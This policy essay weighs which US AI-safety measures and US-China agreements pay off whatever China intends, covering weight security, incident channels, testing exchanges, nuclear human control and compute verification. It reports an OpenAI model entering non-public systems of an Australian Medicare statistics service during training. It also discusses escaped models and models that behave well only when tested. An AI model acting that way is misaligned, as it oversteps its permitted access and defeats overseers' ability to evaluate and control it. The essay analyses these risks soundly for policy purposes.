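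The value of one part of SAFE does depend on China's intentions. SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve. If China is sincere, such a limit could be the American half of a mutual slowdown. If China's concern is instrumental, the limit could use up the American lead, so the regulator would have to account for that lead when setting it. Evaluators and incident reports carry much less of this risk.

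The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary openness reveals only what companies allow (ARI, 2026). The no-regret test partly supports their argument. A careful company bears the whole loss from a delay while its competitors share the benefit of a safer industry, so each company may do less than would be worthwhile for the country.

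### Keeping the weights from thieves

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
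| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. AI companies do not publish the security level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights outside the data centre, on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

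If China is an instrumental rival, better security stops it from cheaply acquiring a frontier model by theft. It also makes American caution more effective, since delaying a release adds little safety if someone steals the model in the meantime. If China's leaders are sincere, criminals and other governments still want the weights, and a Chinese company or intelligence unit might steal them without the leadership's approval. Measures up to about SL3 therefore look worthwhile whatever China intends, because the same criminals would threaten any valuable company.

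The case for SL5 is more doubtful. Security that strict can slow researchers' daily work, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, calls for rules that preserve as much productivity as possible. Delaney's point about leaving China a way to interfere without missiles is another reason to hesitate. But a company can make its weights harder to copy without making its data centre harder to disrupt, so Washington can protect the weights and still keep that kind of deterrence.

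Ideas are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a researcher can reveal an important training method in a short conversation or on a screen that someone else can see. The report identifies 44 ways for such knowledge to leak. Preventing most of them would mean restricting what researchers say to each other, which could also slow safety work. Modest precautions are probably worthwhile whatever China intends, but the strictest ones seem worthwhile only if China is determined to steal the ideas and would save a lot of time by doing so.

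### DNA orders, critical software and alignment research

Laboratories can order custom DNA online. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Even if an AI model gives a terrorist good instructions for making a virus, he still needs the physical material, so screening can stop him at a step the model can't do for him. This is valuable whatever Beijing thinks. Staff have to spend some time reviewing false alarms, and legitimate researchers sometimes have to wait. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that do. But a terrorist can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, perhaps abroad. American screening does some good on its own, though it would do more if other countries screened too.

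Repairing critical software, such as the programs that run hospitals and power grids, protects against Chinese hackers, criminals and escaped AI systems. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Repairs cost money, and a hurried one can break something that worked. American intelligence agencies would also lose some of the flaws they use against other countries, and China would be able to install many of the same repairs. But the United States has a great deal to lose from attacks on its own infrastructure, so repairs are worthwhile whatever China intends, unless those agencies get unusual value from a particular flaw. Some of this work is urgent. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography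 standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alignment research aims to make misbehaviour less likely and easier to detect, rather than to limit the damage as containment does. It matters more as models get better at escaping containment, and American companies need it under either hypothesis about China. It also makes a lead in AI more useful, since a stronger model is worth little if nobody can control it. However, it uses money, compute and skilled people that could have gone into making models more capable. OpenAI said in August that it was investing aggressively in the field and applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Public funding would be most useful for work that helps the whole industry, because no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

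### How much of the lead does safety cost?

The estimate that safety rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to American training costs comes from a November 2025 post by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, which is at most 0.1 per cent of GPT-6's training cost of $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added another 1 per cent for possible later rules on outside audits and on checking where chips are.

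A 2 per cent rise in training costs would cut America's compute advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold (10/1.02). If the tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, as Alexander thinks, and each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, the rise would shorten that lead by three to six days.

OpenAI's monitoring costs more than that. The 20 per cent increase in compute that OpenAI reports applies only to the inference it monitors, not to all of development, as eWeek described it. The effect on the American lead depends on what share of training costs goes to that inference.

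| Assumption | Rise in training cost | Compute advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate | 2% | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Monitoring alone, if it covers half the training bill | 10% | 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Monitoring alone, if it covers the whole bill | 20% | 8.3 | 29 to 58 days |

Even in the last row, most of the lead remains. That row also overstates how much regulation would reduce the lead, since OpenAI chose this monitoring itself and would probably keep much of it without a law.

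Delay could matter more than compute. OpenAI's two pauses in August and September add up to about 25 days, which is 7 per cent of a 12-month lead or 20 per cent of a four-month one. The company has also held back finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these delays slowed one company, and the American lead shrinks by less if its American competitors keep working. The pauses were also partly due to weak containment, since OpenAI might not have needed to stop if it had built better barriers earlier.

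Staff time is harder to measure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. If 5 per cent of a laboratory's researchers worked only on safety compliance, and progress slowed in proportion, the laboratory would lose 18 days a year. That is several times Alexander's figure, and the laboratory could not quickly make up the loss by spending more, because few people have the right skills.

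A narrower lead leaves less room for safety measures. Alexander cites a projection in which looser chip exports would cut the American advantage to about twofold, which he converts to a lead of roughly four to seven months. A 2 per cent rise in costs would still use up only three to six days, but pauses totalling 25 days would use up between 11 and 23 per cent of the lead. Rules that impose delays could use up much more. If the government took three months to approve each model, a four-month lead would shrink to one month, unless companies could use the model for research while they waited.

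Alexander's estimate therefore holds up well for the rules he was describing, but it doesn't apply to licensing or limits on the pace of progress. He also warns against rules like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires yearly assessments from hospitals, schools and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. He thinks such rules could discourage AI adoption among ordinary users, which is where China hopes to win, whereas the safety laws he examined mostly burden a few very rich companies.

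He adds that safety rules might even widen the lead. They push companies to protect their secrets, and a small rule now may prevent one written in panic after a disaster. American caution might also strengthen Chinese officials who want more caution, though only this last benefit depends on China.

### Secrecy, publication and bargaining chips

A critic can reply that few measures are free of regret, because a step that helps today may get in the way of a later agreement. Weight security is the clearest example. If no foreign agent can see into a data centre, Chinese inspectors can't confirm that America is keeping a promise there. Washington might wish it had built its data centres differently if China turned out to be sincere.

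However, inspectors checking a limit on training should not need a copy of the weights, though they may need to know how much compute a company used and for what. Companies could keep tamper-resistant records of compute use from the start, which would cost much less than rebuilding a finished site. It is uncertain whether these records would satisfy either government, but leaving the weights easy to steal would not make a treaty easier to verify.

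Publishing safety research can also help a rival. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. The method also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. A Chinese developer that borrows American alignment methods may end up with a system that is both safer and more capable. Anyone who fears a careful Communist Party more than a careless one would consider this a real loss.

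The usual reply is that a Chinese accident could hurt Americans too, so the United States benefits when Chinese laboratories know how to contain their models. This is persuasive for warnings about failures and methods of detecting an escape, which do little to make a model more capable. It is less persuasive for methods that make a model much better at following orders. The US government can fund research on these methods and decide case by case whether to publish it. Even people who oppose publishing some of it could then expect the funding to pay off whatever China intends.

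America might also lose bargaining power by adopting safeguards before China agrees to do the same, if Beijing would have made concessions in return. It would lose little by adopting safeguards that stop AI models from breaking into other people's computers. Chinese negotiators can see that American companies have their own reasons to want these, so a threat to withhold them would carry little weight.

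## Which agreements with China are worth having even if it signs in bad faith?

The United States can contain and test its own models without China's agreement. But some dangers involve both countries, such as an escaped American model breaking into Chinese networks, and reducing them takes at least a minimal agreement. Such an agreement can be worth signing even if China's leaders are probably insincere, depending on how much the United States would gain if China kept it and lose if China broke it.

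Let *b* be the gain if China keeps the agreement, *c* the loss if it does not, and *p* the probability of sincere compliance. The agreement is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the gain and the loss are equal, it is 0.5. An official who is 40 per cent confident that China is sincere, and has no doubts about enforcement, would sign the first agreement and refuse the second. At that level of confidence, she can accept any agreement whose loss is less than two-thirds of its gain.

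The loss includes only harm that the agreement itself causes. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing broke a promise to report it, Americans might suffer badly, but no more than they would have without the promise. The broken promise adds to *c* only if Americans had relied on it, for instance by cutting back their own monitoring.

The test is also too strict, because it assumes an insincere government breaks every promise. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China is sincere, and a 50 per cent chance that an insincere China would comply anyway because it benefits. The probability that China keeps the agreement is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent, which is enough to justify the agreement even when the gain and the loss are equal.

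The United States risks little from an agreement if neither side has to disarm, little sensitive knowledge changes hands, and any cheating would be either visible or harmless. Both sides are also more likely to comply when each gains directly from doing so. Washington's record with the Soviet Union and China shows how much these conditions matter.

### Four agreements made without trust

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for typed messages. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Each government wanted the other to understand military movements like these, so each had a selfish reason to keep the link working.

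Washington and Moscow also kept their hotline open after a Soviet leader lied over it. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said publicly that this was untrue. The lie did the United States very little harm, since Carter did not have to believe it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed harassment and collisions between American and Soviet warships and aircraft. It barred crews from aiming weapons at the other side's ships in mock attacks, required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, and had the two navies meet every year to review complaints. It did not limit how many ships either country could build or where they could sail. Captains could see for themselves when the other side broke the rules. The agreement stayed in force after the Soviet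 Union invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, shot down a Korean airliner. It reduced dangerous behaviour but did not end it. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, so by signing it gave up few weapons it would otherwise have kept. But other countries had agreed not to keep biological weapons they could use to retaliate,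 and Moscow could gain by secretly breaking the ban.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun a year before the pledge. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Chinese companies could profit from stolen secrets, and Beijing could deny responsibility. Washington lost little by making the promise, because it said it did not steal for American companies anyway. But it also held back sanctions it had been preparing, which was a real loss if China never meant to comply.

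All four cases involved distrust. The hotline and the naval agreement lasted because a government gained little by secretly breaking them, whereas a hidden weapons programme or a stolen design was valuable because the other side did not know about it.

### The AI incident channel

The incident channel of September 2026 is the current agreement closest to the hotline. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at talks before the White House summit. Bessent has since described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

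Neither government has publicly said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The same article describes Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

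A recent case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's servers instead. Washington should probably warn Beijing under Bessent's description, but under the original American proposal it might decide that medical statistics were not a matter of national security. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers might trace the intrusion to American computers and conclude that an intelligence agency was responsible.

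An early warning could prevent that mistake and help the Chinese engineers identify which connections to block. China would have the same reason to warn Washington about an escaped Chinese model, since it would not want American retaliation for an accident. Even a leadership that talked about safety only to gain an advantage might therefore sometimes use the channel honestly.

China could also abuse the channel. Chinese hackers might break into an American port, for example, and Beijing might then falsely report that a model had escaped. The alert would give China an excuse and could delay the American response. Washington can limit the harm by making clear from the start that an alert does not excuse the damage. It can also ask which machines the model controlled and watch whether the attack stops when Beijing says it has shut the model down. If the channel is worth 10 when China uses it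 honestly and −0.5 when China does not, it is worth having unless the chance of bad faith is above about 95 per cent, so almost everyone should want it.

A more likely failure is that nobody answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two countries had a military telephone link. If officials in Washington took a similar silence over an AI incident as a sign of guilt, the channel could make a crisis worse.

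The operators of the Moscow link handled this risk by sending test messages every hour. The AI channel could also be tested regularly, to check in peacetime that someone was on duty at the other end. It would need technical staff as well as diplomats, because if a model were spreading through cloud servers, an engineer would have to work out which servers to isolate, perhaps within minutes. An incident might look like an AI failure to one government and a military attack to the other, so staff would also need to know when to bring in the operators of the separate military crisis link that the two countries are negotiating.

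Negotiating a full list of reportable incidents could take months. At an October event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, including ones already public. The two teams could practise on the Australian case or the Hugging Face break-in without either side revealing a secret. They could then use those cases to agree on one or two clear triggers for reporting, such as a developer losing control of a model running on other people's computers.

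### Comparing ways to test models

The second proposal is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described before Shenzhen. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the planned dialogue mentioned only risks and benefits, so it is unclear how much of this Beijing has accepted.

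Whether such an exchange is safe depends on what the two sides share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification tools are useful only if both governments trust them, which is a reason to develop them together. A protocol can describe how to run a test without describing the model being tested.

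Applied to testing, those questions separate exchanges that sound alike. The scores in this table are invented:

| What the two countries share | Gain if China reciprocates | Loss if it does not | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to isolate a model during a test | 6 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| How to tell whether a model knows it is being tested | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Complete question sets from biological weapons tests | 6 | 9 | 0.60 |

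Advice on isolating AI models is the easiest to share. The US might lose nothing by sharing it, because Americans also benefit when Chinese models are better contained. Research on whether a model recognises a test is riskier to share, because a developer could use it to train a model that behaves well only when tested. The test questions are the most dangerous to share, because a weapons designer could learn from them which steps experts consider hardest, and a Chinese company could train its model to pass the tests.

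Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued at the October event that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraint. His examples, testing for loss of control and for models that behave differently when evaluated, correspond roughly to the first two rows. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, partly because negotiators lacked the data they would need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Even if he is right, narrow technical meetings could go ahead and might produce some of the missing data.

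The 2024 Geneva talks suggest that even talks between engineers could be hard to start. American officials wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials wanted to discuss export controls, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. Engineers with an agreed list of technical topics would be less likely to talk past each other, provided their governments let them keep to the list.

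### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in similar words. It doesn't provide for inspections, and nobody can tell from satellite images whether a person or software would order a launch.

The United States risks little by keeping its 2024 promise to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons, even if China breaks the same promise. American policy already required human control, and the president has strong reasons not to let a machine make a decision that could destroy the country. A Chinese system that could launch by itself would be very dangerous, but the 2024 statement would not have made one more likely or weakened American deterrence.

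The gain is small too. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so Chinese leaders would probably keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, rather than leave it to a machine, even without a promise. The statement's main value may be that Chinese officers and engineers who oppose automation can point to it, and that the two governments can build on it.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests that China and the United States instead go through deployment and decision-making step by step, identify the risks at each step and agree on red lines. He adds that they could also encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle.

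Sun's approach would address a gap in the 2024 statement. A president with three minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but might have no way to check the warning. A promise that covered early warning could therefore be worth much more. But it could also reveal more about how each country's systems work, which an insincere partner could use to plan an attack. Sun accepts that nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness soon, and suggests that scholars and retired officers explore the details first.

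### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The newer understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, and its terms are much less certain. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent first said it required human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

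Under the last of these versions, a commander could order an attack and leave drones to choose their targets, while under the first, a ship's defences might have to wait for a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who presses a button every time a computer recommends it is still involved.

If the promise covers only the launch of major operations, the United States gives up almost nothing, because American commanders want to make those decisions themselves. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 0.5, the threshold would be 0.11. If the promise covers every military decision, a China that cheated could react faster in battle than an America that complied. With a gain of 6 and a loss of 9, the threshold rises to 0.6, so the official who is 40 per cent confident should refuse. She would also struggle to detect a breach, since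 a software update could remove human control from a weapon without changing its appearance.

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal 2026) reports that no joint text has appeared and that neither government has said how it would enforce the commitment. Trump's mention of "joint guardrails" at a press conference does not settle which military decisions the commitment covers. Until China publishes it, Washington should treat it as an opening for negotiation and not change how American forces operate because of it. A short written promise about major operations would be a modest request, and it would be useful to know if China refused to put even that in writing.

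Faisal also reports that Trump said China had agreed to talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks. If those talks take place, they would be a natural place to ask Russia to join the 2024 commitment, as Sun proposes.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists

Both governments have reason to fear a small group that uses AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Even a Chinese leadership that cared only about its own power would not want such an attack to succeed in China. Keeping models from non-state actors was an aim of the May 2026 talks, according to the news digest clawdbytes (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) named AI-assisted terrorism among the dangers the countries share, as does Sun's chapter.

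The United States and China could each require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and AI companies to test whether their models help people build biological weapons before making the weights public. The second rule matters because nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, and a terrorist can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Most of what the United States would do under this agreement would be worth doing without one. If China signed and did nothing, the main American loss would be some business for companies that followed the release rule while Chinese rivals ignored it. If the United States gains 20 when China complies and loses 2 when it doesn't, the agreement is worth signing as long as the probability of compliance is above about 0.09.

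A careless release would often be easy to detect as well, because American evaluators could download the model and test it. They could not see what a Chinese company did with models it kept private, but terrorists would find those models harder to obtain.

Sharing intelligence about suspects would be much riskier. China has called peaceful Uyghur activists terrorists, and Beijing could ask for information about dissidents abroad in the name of AI safety. An agreement should therefore name dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and exclude lists of people. It would also work better if it did not require the two governments to agree about AI's more distant dangers.

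### Complacency, leaks and lost opportunities

Critics can accept the arithmetic but object that the loss estimates are too low, because an agreement that looks harmless may change how Americans behave. If officials expect Beijing to report escaped models, they may spend less on finding them. Members of Congress might decide that the channel has dealt with the problem and lose interest in domestic safety laws. If relying on the channel raised its possible loss from 0.5 to 10, the threshold would rise from about 0.05 to 0.5, making an excellent agreement a poor one.

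This danger is real, but mostly within Washington's control. It can fund American monitoring as though the channel did not exist and avoid treating a lack of Chinese alerts as evidence of safety. Domestic laws should not depend on the channel either. These precautions are easier to take with a channel than with a ban on a whole class of weapons, because few people believe that exchanging warnings makes AI safe.

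Leaks are harder to prevent completely, because a useful warning has to reveal something. If an escaped American model got into hospitals through an unknown software flaw, telling Beijing how it happened would give Chinese hackers the same way in, but keeping the method secret would leave Chinese hospitals exposed. The US could first tell China which networks were at risk, what traffic to block and whether the model was still running, then share the details of the flaw once engineers had a repair. Even the first alert would reveal something about what American monitors can detect. Technical meetings can also help intelligence officers identify experts worth recruiting or hacking, so attendees should be briefed on the risk and should not bring work devices.

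The remaining objection is that small agreements could make a larger one seem unnecessary, which will worry anyone who thinks only a mutual slowdown can prevent disaster. Trump and Xi have limited time and political capital, and after announcing a hotline they may feel they have done enough. Some American officials want to stop there. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

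This cost differs from the others because the United States would bear it even if China kept the narrow agreement faithfully. If *k* is the cost, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *c*). Suppose a stronger agreement would be worth 100 and currently has a 10 per cent chance. A narrow deal with *b* at 10 and *c* at 1 has these thresholds:

| Chance of the stronger agreement after signing | Cost *k* | Confidence needed |
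|---|---|---|
| 11% | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 9% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.55 |

A small effect on the larger negotiation can therefore matter more than whether China keeps the narrow deal. Cold War history gives some reason to expect a helpful effect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on nuclear missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But better relations probably helped produce all four agreements, so the timing doesn't show that the small ones led to the large ones.

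A narrow agreement may also have little chance of displacing a stronger one at present, because a stronger one is unlikely anyway. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. If a stronger agreement has only a 2 per cent chance, a narrow one can reduce its expected value by at most 2 points on this scale, which would put the threshold at 0.27. The objection would be stronger if serious negotiations on a slowdown began and one government offered a hotline instead. Negotiators could guard against that by including a date and topic for the next round in each narrow agreement.

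## How far can verification take the place of trust?

The United States can sign a hotline agreement without much checking, because it loses little if China cheats. A limit on frontier AI is riskier, because China could secretly continue development and pull ahead while the United States stood still. An official who is only 40 per cent confident of China's sincerity would therefore refuse to sign such a limit on trust alone, but she might accept if she expected to catch cheating early enough to respond.

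### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the two countries agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without agreed safety measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four questions. Did the declared training runs happen as the companies described them? Do the resulting models meet the rules? Did the declared data centres also run large undeclared jobs? And is either country hiding large data centres or scattered groups of chips?

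Inspectors verifying a limit on deployment, meaning the use of finished models, would have to check the answers a model gives as well as how a company trained it. Testing public chatbots from outside would not be enough, because a government could run a dangerous model privately for cyberattacks or AI research.

A cheating government needs to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training records but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

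Most proposals focus on compute because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Algorithms and data fit on a small drive, and electricity has too many other uses. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chips with nuclear material, which also has civilian and military uses and comes from a few producers. But China has its own chipmakers, so it would also have to admit inspectors to their factories.

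### What each method can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use by itself, those that need access to the other country, and those that need special hardware. The first kind is the only one the United States can start using without China's help.

| Method | What it can detect | What the other side learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
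| Chip registry and location checks | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Hidden rooms, extra chips, tampering | Layout, security and perhaps trade secrets | Usable once governments grant access |
| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | Only what is visible from above | In use |
| Power records | Smaller sites with unusual electricity use | Activity at factories and other businesses | Promising, but untried for chips across a country |
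| Records of chip workloads | False or missing claims about what chips did | Possibly models and code | Needs more research and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any cheating that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Quick to start, of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Any kind of cheating | Potentially far more than compliance | In use, of uncertain reliability |

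A chip registry would begin with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which matched only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the facilities that house them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. A secret training run on 20,000 chips would use less than 2 per cent of the Chinese total. The registry would also give each government a list of the other's data centres, which it could attack in a war, but Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow accepted the same risk when they exchanged the locations of nuclear bases.

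Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras, but they cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not work yet.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, the older Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, spread over two years, would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide a load that size.

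A developer could instead split the training among many small clusters. The smallest cluster Parshall considers has 16 chips and uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes. It would stand out on its own meter because it runs day and night. Utilities have found loads like this before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering local lines with the power its customers paid for, tracked down cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

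A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory is much harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make. His figures are for the United States and exclude sites that generate their own power. In China, American analysts would also need Beijing to hand over its electricity records.

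Besides finding the chips, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Each chip could sign a record of its own work, or attached devices could sample the data passing between chips. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a declared training run on their own chips to see whether they get the same result, and use power meters to check that nothing else large was running.

Records made by the chips would be the most detailed, but also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the security features these records would rely on. Some flaws are permanent, so removing them would mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that engineers could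 build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new features inside chips would take years. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the devices, because the most thorough ones would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

People may notice violations that technical monitoring misses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, and anyone on a project that large might report a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, and promising asylum to them and their families. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project would still be taking a terrible risk. As AI does more of the research, secret projects will also need fewer engineers, which leaves fewer people who could report them.

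Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a country's permission, and they have often alerted the inspectors who monitor civilian nuclear programmes. But if Washington published its evidence to convince other countries, Beijing might work out how Washington obtained it and close off the source.

### Detection against speed

Suppose all these methods together have a 60 per cent chance each year of catching a secret project. The chance that a project lasting *T* years escapes detection is then 0.4 to the power *T*. This is 6 per cent for a three-year project and 63 per cent for a six-month project. Inspectors would need an annual detection rate of 99 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the six-month project.

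They also have to find it early enough for someone to act. If Washington needs three months to respond, the chance of finding it too late rises to 8 per cent for the three-year project and 80 per cent for the six-month one.

These results show how much trust verification can replace. In the assurance game described earlier, Washington needed to be 83 per cent confident of Chinese restraint if being exploited meant losing 20 points, but only 50 per cent confident if safeguards cut the loss to 4. If timely detection is what cuts the loss, verification lowers the required confidence to 57 per cent for the three-year project, which is most of the possible reduction, but only to 81 per cent for the six-month project.

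Verification can also make an insincere government comply. Suppose China would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. It would try the six-month project, which would probably go undetected, but not the three-year one. An official who is 40 per cent confident that China is sincere could then be much more confident that it would keep an agreement that takes years to violate, provided Washington would impose the penalty.

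The time needed to cheat is falling because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Parshall puts the current gain at threefold a year. He also cites an assumption of 50 per cent a year under a treaty that restricts research as well as chips, like the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The table applies both rates to a project that would need two years on 20,000 chips if it started now, keeping the detection rate at 60 per cent.

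| Start date | Time needed if efficiency triples each year | Chance of escape | Time needed if efficiency rises 50% each year | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 16% | 24 months | 16% |
| In one year | 8 months | 54% | 16 months | 29% |
| In two years | 2.7 months | 82% | 10.7 months | 44% |

The project could use its greater efficiency to hide rather than to finish sooner. After two years of threefold gains, it could run for the full 24 months on about 2,200 chips and less than 4 megawatts, which satellites might miss. The detection rate would then fall below 60 per cent.

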